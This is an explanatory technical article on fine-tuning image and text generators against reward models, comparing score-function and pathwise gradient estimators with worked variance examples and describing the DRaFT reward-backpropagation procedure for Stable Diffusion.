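# Preference learning in generative models with differentiable and non-differentiable rewards

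## From a preference to a change in the model's weights

Preference learning is a stage of training that moves a generative model towards outputs that people prefer or that pass some check its developers care about. It follows pretraining, in which a model of images, speech, video or text learns to imitate a very large body of data. A model trained only to imitate reproduces the careless examples in that data along with the good ones. Most methods therefore score each output with a number, called a reward, and adjust the model's weights so that its outputs score higher.

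Given the prompt "wolf", the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.4 starts from random noise, removes some of it in each of 50 steps, and ends with a picture of a wolf. A second network, the LAION aesthetics predictor, rates the picture from 1 to 10, imitating 176,000 ratings that people gave to images. A training algorithm uses the rating to make a small change to the image model's weights, then the cycle repeats with another prompt. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) and *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) both describe almost exactly this experiment, with the same model, predictor and 45 animal names, but they use the rating to change the weights in quite different ways.

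### From noise to an image, or to a sentence

A diffusion model learns to undo damage. During pretraining, developers take a clean image $x_0$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t^2}$$

A larger $t$ means more noise and less image. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$ with weights $\theta$ takes the noisy image $x_t$, the prompt $c$ and the noise level $t$, and predicts the added noise. Training minimizes the squared error of this prediction.

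Generation runs the other way. The procedure that turns noise into an output, the sampler, starts from pure noise $x_T$. At each step the network's prediction yields an estimate of the finished image, $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \sigma_t \epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$, and the sampler then puts back a slightly smaller dose of the predicted noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\epsilon_\theta$$

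The early, high-noise steps settle the picture's layout, and the late, low-noise steps settle its detail. Clark and colleagues used this rule, called DDIM, in which the starting noise determines the final picture. Other samplers draw fresh noise at every step, so $x_{t-1}$ is a sample from a Gaussian distribution whose mean the network supplies. Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a compressed representation called the latent, and a separate decoder network turns the last latent into pixels.

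Many newer image and video generators use a closely related method, flow matching. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form, which blends image and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, where $x_0$ is the image and $x_1$ is the noise. The network learns to predict the velocity along that line, $x_1 - x_0$. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocity back to $t=0$ in small steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model trained in the paper, uses 40 steps by default. The standard sampler adds no randomness after drawing the starting noise.

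Most language models instead generate text autoregressively, from left to right. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, samples one, and adds it to the text before continuing. Tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel can be made slightly redder. Continuous and discrete outputs don't correspond exactly to images and text, however. Some image generators are also autoregressive, and the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish et al., 2026) describes diffusion language models that start from a fully masked text and fill in many tokens in parallel.

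### Where the score comes from

Some rewards are learned. Developers show people two outputs for the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a network to predict the choice. That network is a reward model. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state for text and which carries over to images unchanged. If $x_w$ is the preferred output and $x_l$ the other one, the probability of the observed choice is

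$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \frac{e^{r(x_w,c)}}{e^{r(x_w,c)} + e^{r(x_l,c)}} = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(\cdot)$, written with brackets, is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of this probability over the recorded comparisons:

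$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big)\big]$$

The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every picture of a wolf would not change the loss, so the comparisons do not establish that a wolf picture with a score of 3 is better than a teapot picture with a score of 2.

Three reward models of this kind recur in the literature on image generators.

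- PickScore comes from Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, who built a web application in which people typed their own prompts, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. They used 583,747 such judgements to fine-tune CLIP, a network that maps texts and images into one vector space. The score is the scaled inner product of the two vectors.
- ImageReward comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*. Trained annotators ranked between four and nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 compared pairs.
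- HPSv2 has the largest base of the three. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) describes 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs of images, again with CLIP as the network to fine-tune.

These models predict people's choices only moderately well. Xu and colleagues measured 65.1% accuracy on held-out comparisons, about the rate at which two of their annotators agreed (65.3%). Kirstain and colleagues reported 70.5% for PickScore, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing, on a measure that gives half a point when either the label or the prediction is a tie. They call the result superhuman, which overstates it, because the experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers who had to guess strangers' choices without knowing what those strangers had in mind when they wrote the prompt. Part of the remaining error is disagreement about taste, which a single score for everybody cannot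 capture. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead uses the Pick-a-Pic records to fit separate rewards for 631 individual users.

Other rewards are hand-specified: a developer writes down a rule. Black and colleagues fixed the image size at 512 by 512 pixels and rewarded a small file after JPEG compression, or in another run a large one. They chose file size partly because captions hardly ever mention it, so no prompt can ask for it. Liu and colleagues used an object detector to check how many objects an image contains. For a prompt that asks for $N_{\text{ref}}$ objects and an image that shows $N_{\text{gen}}$, the reward is

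$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

so three wolves where the prompt asked for four earn 0.75. For legible text they counted the edits $N_e$ needed to turn the lettering in the image into the requested words and set $r = \max(1 - N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\, 0)$, with $N_{\text{ref}}$ now the number of characters requested. A ten-character sign with two wrong letters earns 0.8. Rules like these need no human comparisons and leave little room for dispute about what they measure. What they measure is narrow, though. The counting rule gives four ugly wolves full marks.

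### The common objective, and how it fails

Whatever the source of the reward, most methods aim at some version of one objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[r(x,c)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. Here $p_\theta$ is the distribution of outputs from the model in training, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is that of the reference model, the pretrained generator from which training starts. The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, which is zero while the two distributions agree and grows as they part, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

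The objective has an exact solution, which Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, write as

$$p^*(x \mid c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\, e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

The ideal trained model is the reference model with its outputs reweighted. If the reference model draws two particular wolves equally often and their rewards differ by $\beta$, the ideal model draws the better one about 2.7 times as often. A small $\beta$ lets the reward dominate, while a large one keeps the model close to the reference. Adding ten points to every wolf's reward also changes nothing, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward does no harm. In a diffusion model, developers can apply the penalty separately at each denoising step, and Uehara and colleagues show that the optimal distribution over finished images stays the same.

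Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty preserves variety and keeps the model near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate. Black and colleagues used no penalty and instead chose by hand the last saved version of each model before its images began to deteriorate.

Reward hacking, also called reward overoptimisation, is a rise in the measured reward without a matching rise, or with a fall, in what the reward was meant to measure. The training run records only the measured reward, so a rising reward curve is not enough to detect the problem. To guard against it, Liu and colleagues tracked four further measures of image quality, on prompts from a separate benchmark, while they trained on object counts or lettering.

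### Slope or value

The last step in the wolf example is updating the weights, which the two groups did differently. Clark and colleagues used the slope of the reward. They computed how the aesthetic rating would change if each pixel changed a little, then worked back through the decoder and the denoising steps to find which direction to move the weights. They updated only the LoRA weights, which are small low-rank matrices added to the frozen network. Black and colleagues used only the value of the reward. In each round, they generated 256 images, compared each rating with the running average for its prompt, and shifted the weights to make the denoising steps behind the better-rated images more probable. This method didn't use the predictor's internals, so a person could have supplied the ratings instead.

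Reward-gradient training differentiates the reward and passes the gradient back through the generator, using an estimator called the pathwise gradient. Some papers call it direct reward backpropagation or first-order training. Sampled-reward training uses only the reward values of sampled outputs, with the score-function gradient as its estimator. Papers call it policy-gradient, zeroth-order or reinforcement-learning training, but usage of the last name varies. Uehara and colleagues classify both approaches as reinforcement learning, whereas Clark and colleagues present their reward-gradient method as an alternative to it.

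The slope carries much more information than the value. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and the slope gives the direction in which to change each one, while the value is a single number for the whole image. Clark and colleagues therefore argue that reinforcement learning throws away useful information whenever a gradient is available. But the slope comes from the predictor, not from the people whose ratings it imitates, so it also points towards whatever the predictor overrates. Much of the later evidence bears on how much this matters in practice.

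Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a third approach, trains the generator directly on the comparison pairs, without a separate reward function. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it for language models.

### Where the chain can break

The slope has a long way to travel. With $z$ for the last latent and $x$ for the decoded image, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

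and one missing factor is enough to lose the whole product.

The chain of derivatives can break at the reward itself. If a pixel in a picture of three wolves becomes slightly darker, the count stays at three, so the slope of the counting rule is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the count jumps. The chain can also break partway through the reward. Black and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each image, then scored the description against the prompt with a second network. Both parts are neural networks, but the first passes discrete words to the second, which breaks the chain. Clark and colleagues point out that developers can often approximate a hand-specified rule in differentiable form, known as a surrogate reward. They applied their own method to compressibility and object detection.

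Further back, the decoder is usually a neural network and passes gradients, but rounding its output to whole-number pixel values or writing it to a file stops them. Token sampling is a harder obstacle. Even if a reward model for text is differentiable, its gradient cannot pass through the random draw that turns probabilities into particular words. Rafailov and colleagues give this as the reason for using reinforcement learning on language models. The last possible obstacle is the sampler. The updates of a diffusion or flow sampler are differentiable, so gradients generally stop there either because the generator runs behind an interface that returns only finished images or because developers choose to cut them, for example to save memory.

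Whether a reward is differentiable, whether a sampler is differentiable and whether a training method uses the gradient of either are separate questions. A reward is differentiable if a small change in the output changes the score smoothly. A sampler is differentiable if a small change in the weights changes the output smoothly. Reward-gradient training needs both, but a method can ignore the gradients even when both are available. For example, PickScore and flow samplers are both differentiable, but Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore's values alone. JPEG file size is not differentiable, so using it as the reward in reward-gradient training requires a differentiable surrogate, even if the sampler is differentiable.

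Randomness in the sampler does not block the gradient. Clark and colleagues found that a sampler with fresh noise at every step worked about as well as DDIM. Sampled-reward training needs randomness because it must compare different outputs for one prompt and compute how probable each step was. A standard flow sampler is deterministic after its first draw. It suits reward-gradient training unchanged, but Liu and colleagues had to add noise to its steps before they could use it for sampled-reward training.

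## Two ways to estimate the gradient of an expected reward

Reward-gradient training and sampled-reward training both try to raise the average reward of a model's outputs:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[r(x)] = \int r(x)\, p_\theta(x)\, dx$$

The formula omits the prompt and the KL penalty, which do not affect the argument. To raise $J$, an algorithm needs the gradient of $J$ with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta J$. Nobody can compute the integral exactly, because it runs over every picture the model might produce. Training therefore estimates the gradient from a batch of samples, and each batch gives a different estimate. An estimator is unbiased if its estimates average out to the true gradient over many batches. Its variance is the average squared distance of its estimates from their own average. Averaging $N$ independent samples divides the variance by $N$, so halving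 the typical error takes four times as many samples.

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes estimators that differentiate the probability of a sample from those that differentiate the path that produced it. It also describes a third kind, the measure-valued gradient, which needs two evaluations of the reward for every parameter, far too many for a large network.

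### The score-function gradient

The weights affect $J$ only through the probabilities $p_\theta(x)$, since a given picture earns the same reward throughout training. Differentiating inside the integral gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \int r(x)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)\, dx$$

A batch of samples cannot estimate this directly, because $\nabla_\theta p_\theta$ is not a probability density. But the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta = \nabla_\theta p_\theta / p_\theta$, so $\nabla_\theta p_\theta$ equals $p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, and the integral becomes an average again:

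$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

To use the formula, an algorithm draws a sample, gets its reward, computes the change to the weights that would make the sample more probable, and scales that change by the reward. Statisticians call $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ the score, which gives the method its name. This score is unrelated to the score a reward model gives a picture.

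The formula needs only the reward's value, not its gradient. The samples can also be discrete. For a language model, $\log p_\theta$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in the text.

The average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is zero, because probabilities always add up to one: $\int \nabla_\theta p_\theta\, dx = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$. Subtracting a constant $b$, the baseline, from every reward therefore leaves the average estimate where it was:

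$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The choice of $b$ does change the variance, often by a lot.

The derivation fails if the parameter sets the boundary of the possible outputs. In an example from Mohamed and colleagues, $x$ is uniform between 0 and $\theta$ and the reward is $x$. The average reward is $\theta/2$, so the true gradient is $1/2$, but the score-function formula gives $-1/2$. A sampler built from Gaussian steps avoids this problem because Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere.

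### The pathwise gradient

The other derivation starts from the way a computer draws a sample. It first draws noise $\epsilon$ from a fixed distribution and then transforms it: $x = g(\epsilon, \theta)$. For a Gaussian with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the transformation is $x = \theta + \sigma\epsilon$. For DDIM it is the whole sampler, with the starting noise as $\epsilon$. The weights no longer appear in the distribution over which the average runs, so the derivative can move inside:

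$$\nabla_\theta J = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[r(g(\epsilon,\theta))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\nabla r(x) \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

The algorithm holds the noise fixed and computes how the finished sample would shift if the weights changed, and how much that shift would change the reward. Moving the derivative inside the average is valid only if the reward has no jumps.

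Researchers in several fields derived both estimators independently, so both have many names. Mohamed and colleagues trace the score-function gradient to the 1960s, when one of its first uses was designing nuclear reactors. In reinforcement learning it is called the REINFORCE algorithm. The pathwise gradient dates from 1983, when it was called infinitesimal perturbation analysis. Machine-learning researchers now mostly call it the reparameterisation trick.

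### Why the two agree

The two formulas look unrelated, but for Gaussian noise and a smooth reward they have the same average. With $x = \theta + \epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$ is $x - \theta$, which is just $\epsilon$, and $\partial x/\partial\theta$ is 1. The claim to prove is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x)\,\epsilon] = \mathbb{E}[r'(x)]$$

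which is Stein's identity. The proof uses one property of the normal density $\varphi(\epsilon)$, that its derivative is $-\epsilon\,\varphi(\epsilon)$. Integration by parts then gives

$$\int r(\theta+\epsilon)\,\epsilon\,\varphi(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon = -\int r(\theta+\epsilon)\,\varphi'(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon = \int r'(\theta+\epsilon)\,\varphi(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

The boundary terms vanish unless the reward grows absurdly fast. For noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the identity reads $\mathbb{E}[r(x)\,\epsilon] = \sigma\,\mathbb{E}[r'(x)]$.

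If larger noise values tend to come with larger rewards, the reward slopes upwards on average. The score-function gradient estimates this average slope from the correlation between noise and reward, while the pathwise gradient averages the slopes computed at each sample. The two are equal in expectation even if the reward has corners, but not if it has jumps, because integration by parts adds a term at each jump.

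### A curved reward

Let $x$ come from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, and let the reward be $r(x) = -(x-3)^2$, which is highest at $x = 3$. The average reward is $-(\theta-3)^2 - 1$. At $\theta = 0$ it equals $-10$, and its gradient is 6.

The pathwise estimate from one sample is $-2(\epsilon - 3) = 6 - 2\epsilon$. The score-function estimate is $-(\epsilon-3)^2\epsilon$, or $\big(10-(\epsilon-3)^2\big)\epsilon$ with the mean reward as the baseline. The table shows each estimate's value for two draws of $\epsilon$, its single-sample variance, and the number of samples needed to reduce its standard error to 0.2.

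| Estimator | Draw $\epsilon = 1$ | Draw $\epsilon = -1$ | Variance | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathwise | 4 | 8 | 4 | 100 |
| Score-function, no baseline | −4 | 16 | 222 | 5,550 |
| Score-function, baseline −10 | 6 | 6 | 82 | 2,050 |

All three average 6 over the two draws. Without a baseline, the first draw gives the wrong sign. Its reward of $-4$ is much better than average but negative, so the formula moves the weights away from that draw. Subtracting $-10$ turns the reward into an advantage of 6, and the update points the right way. These two draws make the baseline look more effective than it is, since a draw of $\epsilon = -2$ still gives an estimate of 30.

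For any constant baseline $b$, the variance in this example is $222 + 24b + b^2$. It is smallest at $b = -12$, where it equals 78, so the mean reward is close to the best baseline but not equal to it. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the reward of a noise-free sample as the baseline. In this example that reward is $-9$, which would give a variance of 87.

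A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, which makes baselines even more important. Adding 100 to every reward in this example would leave the pathwise estimates unchanged, because the constant has zero gradient, but would raise the variance of the score-function gradient without a baseline from 222 to 7,822.

### A linear reward in many dimensions

Now let $x$ have $d$ coordinates, each with its own mean $\theta_i$ and independent noise of variance 1, and let the reward be $a \cdot x$ for a fixed vector $a$. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to $\theta$ is $a$. The reward's gradient with respect to $x$ is also $a$ at every point, so every pathwise estimate is exact and the variance is zero.

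At $\theta = 0$ the score-function estimate for coordinate $i$ is $x_i \sum_j a_j x_j$. The term with $j = i$ averages $a_i$, as it should, and contributes $2a_i^2$ to the variance. Every other term averages zero but contributes $a_j^2$. The variance for one coordinate is therefore $|a|^2 + a_i^2$, and the total over all coordinates is

$$(d+1)\,|a|^2$$

Suppose every $a_i$ is 1 and $d$ is 786,432, the number of colour values in a 512 by 512 picture. Each component of the true gradient is 1, and a single estimate of it has a standard deviation of about 887. Subtracting a baseline would not reduce this, because the mean reward is already zero.

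Mohamed and colleagues explain that the score-function estimator has trouble because it multiplies each coordinate's noise by the whole reward, to which all the coordinates contribute. For each parameter, the pathwise gradient includes only the path through which that parameter affects the reward. For a Gaussian mean, the variance of the pathwise gradient is at most the square of the reward's steepest slope, regardless of the number of dimensions.

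The problem is less severe for a real generator than this example suggests, because its weights do not shift every pixel independently. If only one parameter moves the mean, along a single direction $u$ of length 1, the variance is $|a|^2 + (a \cdot u)^2$, which does not grow with $d$ as long as $|a|$ stays the same. More generally, the variance depends on the number of independent directions in which the weights can move the output. This probably helps explain how Black and colleagues improved an image model with only 256 images per round.

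### A reward with a jump

Pass-or-fail checks give the opposite result. Let the reward be 1 if $x$ is above 0 and 0 otherwise, with $\theta = -1$. The average reward is the probability of passing, 0.159. Its derivative is the normal density one standard deviation from the mean, $\varphi(1) = 0.242$, so raising $\theta$ would increase the average reward.

The slope of this reward is zero at every sample, so the pathwise estimate is always 0. The score-function estimate is $\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$ exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.242 and its variance is 0.34. Suh and colleagues use the same step function to show that the pathwise gradient can be biased when the score-function gradient is not.

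Integration by parts shows where the missing gradient went. For a reward that jumps by $h$ at the point $c$ and is smooth elsewhere, Stein's identity becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x)\,\epsilon] = \mathbb{E}[r'(x)] + h\,\varphi(c-\theta)$$

The pathwise gradient contains only the first term on the right. In the example, that term is zero and the whole gradient comes from the jump. Comparing the pathwise estimates in a batch does not reveal the error, because they are all identical.

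The score-function gradient can also be of little use here. At $\theta = -4$, only about one sample in 32,000 passes, so more than 99% of batches of 256 contain no pass and give an estimate of zero. The estimator is still unbiased because the rare batches that do contain a pass give estimates that are, on average, far larger than the true gradient.

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the pathwise gradient unbiased, but most batches of practical size still give a wrong estimate. If the reward rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 0.01 around zero, again with $\theta = -1$, about one sample in 413 lands on the ramp and returns a slope of 100. The rest return zero. In a batch of 100 samples, there is a 78% chance that none lands on the ramp, so that every sample gives a gradient of zero and the estimate looks precise. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.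 The true variance, about 24 here, is inversely proportional to the width of the ramp, so a wider ramp reduces the variance but also changes the reward.

More training does not necessarily fix this. Suh and colleagues ran gradient descent on simulated throwing tasks in which a ball could hit or miss an obstacle. In one task, the pathwise gradient stalled on a flat stretch that the score-function gradient got past. In another, the aim was to hit a pivoting bar as hard as possible. The pathwise gradient improved the hit until the ball missed the bar, and then could not recover. The score-function gradient settled at a safe distance from the point where the ball would miss, because some of its noisy samples had already missed.

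### Chains of many steps

A diffusion sampler with fresh noise at every step is a chain of Gaussian draws, $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t\epsilon_t$, where the network supplies the mean $\mu_\theta$. Uehara and colleagues write the probability of the whole chain as the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the score-function gradient becomes

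$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\epsilon_t^\top}{\sigma_t}\, \frac{\partial \mu_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

Each term differentiates a single step and takes $x_t$ as given, so the algorithm never has to compute the probability of the finished picture, which would be very hard. The formula divides by $\sigma_t$, so Liu and colleagues had to add noise to a flow sampler.

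The pathwise gradient has to follow the effect of each step through all the later ones:

$$\frac{dr}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla r(x_0)\left(\prod_{i=1}^{t-1} \frac{\partial x_{i-1}}{\partial x_i}\right) \frac{\partial \mu_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial \theta}$$

Each factor in the product is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one step's outputs with respect to its inputs. In a sampler with 50 steps, the contribution of the first and noisiest step passes through 49 Jacobians. It would grow 107-fold if each Jacobian stretched a change by 10%, and less than 0.6% of it would be left if each shrank a change by 10%. Slight stretching or shrinking at each step is therefore enough to make the early steps, which settle the layout, dominate the gradient or contribute almost nothing to it.

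Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradients are Not All You Need* that the same product of Jacobians appears whenever someone differentiates through a repeated process, such as a physics simulation, a recurrent network or an optimiser. If the Jacobian is the same at every step, the product explodes when any of its eigenvalues is larger than 1 in magnitude and vanishes when all are smaller. The product also explodes in a chaotic system, where tiny differences at the start lead to very different endings.

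An exploding gradient is the correct derivative for one particular draw of noise. The average reward can still vary smoothly with the weights, because the steep rises and falls of individual runs cancel out. When Metz and colleagues averaged the loss of a simulated four-legged robot over many random seeds, the curve was smooth, but the variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. Averaging over more samples can't offset that growth for long. They also found a milder version of the problem without any chain of steps, in a loss with fine ripples, because even low ripples can have steep sides.

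The damage can come from very few samples. *∇Mimic* (2026) describes training a simulated humanoid with pathwise gradients in batches of 131,072 samples. In the update that ended one run, a single sample had a gradient 2.2 billion times the median, while most of the batch looked normal. The usual remedy is to scale down the batch's gradient when it is too large, but here that would have reduced every other sample's contribution to almost nothing.

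Gradients do not always explode over long chains of steps. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of differentiable simulation, describes a simulated chain that hits a single wall and then flies away. Its gradients stopped spreading after forty steps, however long the simulation ran. Metz and colleagues differentiated through a program that packs discs into a box, and got usable gradients when they started near a stable packing but not when they started from random positions. Their examples show that gradients can explode, but not how often. In their experiment with a learned optimiser, for instance, they tried ten starting points and directions and picked the one that best showed the instability. A diffusion sampler is trained to bring noisy inputs back towards plausible pictures, so its behaviour has to be measured rather than inferred from results on robots.

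The score-function gradient contains no product of Jacobians. Suh and colleagues prove a bound on its variance that, for a sampler with $T$ steps of $n$ dimensions each and the same noise level $\sigma$ throughout, takes the form

$$\mathrm{Var} \le \frac{B_r^2\, B_\mu^2}{N} \cdot \frac{T n}{\sigma^2}$$

where $B_r$ is the largest possible size of the reward and $B_\mu$ limits how strongly the weights can move the mean of one step. The steepness of the reward does not appear, nor does that of the later steps. Length costs something here too, but the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps and not exponentially. In their simulation of a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, the pathwise gradient became the noisier of the two as the simulated time increased.

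*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang et al., 2026) compares the two estimators at individual denoising steps. The estimators' formulas differ by exactly the factor of $\sigma_t$ in Stein's identity, so they would agree on average if both used the reward of the finished picture. Many pathwise methods instead apply the reward to the network's immediate guess at the finished picture, which is the average of all the pictures the noisy one might become. At high-noise steps that average is blurry, and Lee and colleagues find that its reward gives a low-variance but severely biased gradient. The bias comes from using this guess, so running the sampler to the end avoids it.

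The score-function gradient has trouble at the other end of the chain. Lee and colleagues call it unbiased but increasingly noisy at low-noise steps. Much of the noise in the gradient comes from dividing by $\sigma_t$. When $\sigma_t$ is small, the noise added at that step hardly affects the reward, but the reward still varies with the noise at all the other steps. Dividing by $\sigma_t$ magnifies this unrelated variation, and a constant baseline cannot remove it.

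### Mixing the two estimates

Since the estimators fail in different places, an algorithm can compute both and take a weighted average. With $\hat g_1$ for the pathwise estimate and $\hat g_0$ for the score-function estimate, the mixture is

$$\hat g_\alpha = \alpha\,\hat g_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0$$

If the two come from independent samples, the variance of the mixture is $\alpha^2 V_1 + (1-\alpha)^2 V_0$, where $V_1$ and $V_0$ are their separate variances. It is smallest at

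$$\alpha = \frac{V_0}{V_0 + V_1}$$

This is inverse-variance weighting. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 2018 work by Parmas and others on chaotic control problems.

For the curved reward, with variances of 4 and 82, the best weight on the pathwise estimate is 0.95, and the mixture has a variance of 3.8. A second sample is better used for another pathwise estimate, since averaging the two would reduce the variance to 2. If the pathwise and score-function estimates come from the same draw, they are correlated, and the best weight on the pathwise estimate is exactly 1, so the score-function estimate adds nothing. Mixing helps when we don't know in advance which estimator will be better, or when the better one changes between steps or regions.

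This rule fails for the reward with a jump. Every pathwise estimate is 0, so the measured variance is 0 and the formula puts all the weight on the pathwise estimator, which is wrong here. Suh and colleagues therefore add a check. They measure the distance $B$ between the two averaged estimates, choose a tolerance $\gamma$ for the error, and compute a margin $m$ for the uncertainty in the score-function estimate. If $\alpha B$ is larger than $\gamma - m$, they reduce the weight $\alpha$ to $(\gamma - m)/B$. If $m$ exceeds $\gamma$, they use only the score-function estimate. In the example, $B$ is 0.242 with plenty of samples. If $\gamma - m$ is 0.05, $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.21 and the mixture gives 0.192, which is within 0.05 of the true gradient.

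They tested the method on simulated contact problems. When one block had to push another through a soft spring, the pathwise gradient did better than the score-function gradient. When the spring was a hundred times stiffer, the score-function gradient did better. The mixture performed close to the better of the two in both cases. In a tennis-like task with 21 parameters and 200 time steps, the policy trained with the pathwise gradient still missed many of the balls at the end of training. The policies trained with the mixture and the score-function gradient both learned to return them, and the mixture learned slightly faster.

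Onoda and colleagues repeated these experiments and found the method hard to use, because the tolerance that worked ranged from 0.005 in one task to 100 million in another. Their replacement compares the spread of the slopes with the spread of the rewards. If a reward is smooth and its values vary a lot between nearby samples, its slopes cannot all be the same unless the reward is a straight line. Apart from a statistical margin, they trust the pathwise gradient only if

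$$\mathrm{Var}[\nabla r] \;\ge\; 2(1-c)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[r]}{\sigma^2} - 2\,\big|\mathbb{E}[\nabla r]\big|^2$$

and otherwise set $\alpha$ to zero. The constant $c$ allows for rewards that are not exactly quadratic. With $c = 0$, both sides equal 4 for the curved reward, so it just passes. With $c = 0.3$, the value they used in all these tasks, the step reward has 0 on the left and 0.19 on the right, and the test correctly rejects its pathwise gradient.

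On standard robot-control tasks, however, Onoda and colleagues did not need such a test. They made the contacts 10 times stiffer than usual for a four-legged robot and 50 times stiffer for a hopping one, and plain inverse-variance weighting, applied separately at each time step, still matched or beat the more elaborate methods. They conclude that variance, not bias, was the main obstacle in these tasks. This is good evidence about simulators that model contact as a stiff but continuous spring, but weak evidence about rewards that count objects or check spelling. Those rewards are discontinuous, so a measured variance of zero would still give all the weight to the wrong estimator.

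## Passing the reward's gradient back through the sampler

Reward-gradient training applies the pathwise gradient to a complete image generator. Clark and colleagues call their version Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT). Its simplest form differentiates the reward through every operation that produced the image. This takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, and most later variants are designed to reduce these problems.

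### One update of the weights

For the prompt "wolf" and Stable Diffusion 1.4, one update runs like this:

1. The algorithm draws the starting noise $x_T$ and runs the 50 DDIM steps. Each step evaluates the network twice, with the prompt $c$ and with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and takes $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)$ as the predicted noise, with $w = 7.5$. This technique, classifier-free guidance, exaggerates the effect of the prompt.
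2. The decoder turns the last latent into pixels.
3. The reward model scores the pixels.
4. The algorithm computes the slope of the score with respect to every pixel and then, through the decoder, with respect to every number in the last latent.
5. It carries this slope back through the denoising steps, from the last to the first. At each step it also computes which change to the weights would raise the score.
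6. It adds up these changes over a batch of pictures and moves the LoRA weights slightly in that direction.

Let $\lambda_t$ be the slope of the reward with respect to the latent $x_t$. It starts as $\lambda_0 = \nabla r(x_0)$, with the decoder counted as part of $r$, and the fifth step repeats

$$\lambda_t = \left(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}\lambda_{t-1}$$

The backward pass builds up the product of Jacobians one factor at a time, and each step adds a term to $g$, the gradient for the weights. A latent in Stable Diffusion has 16,384 numbers, so each Jacobian has 268 million entries. The software computes each Jacobian's product with $\lambda$ directly, without forming the full matrix, which takes a small multiple of the compute needed to run the network once.

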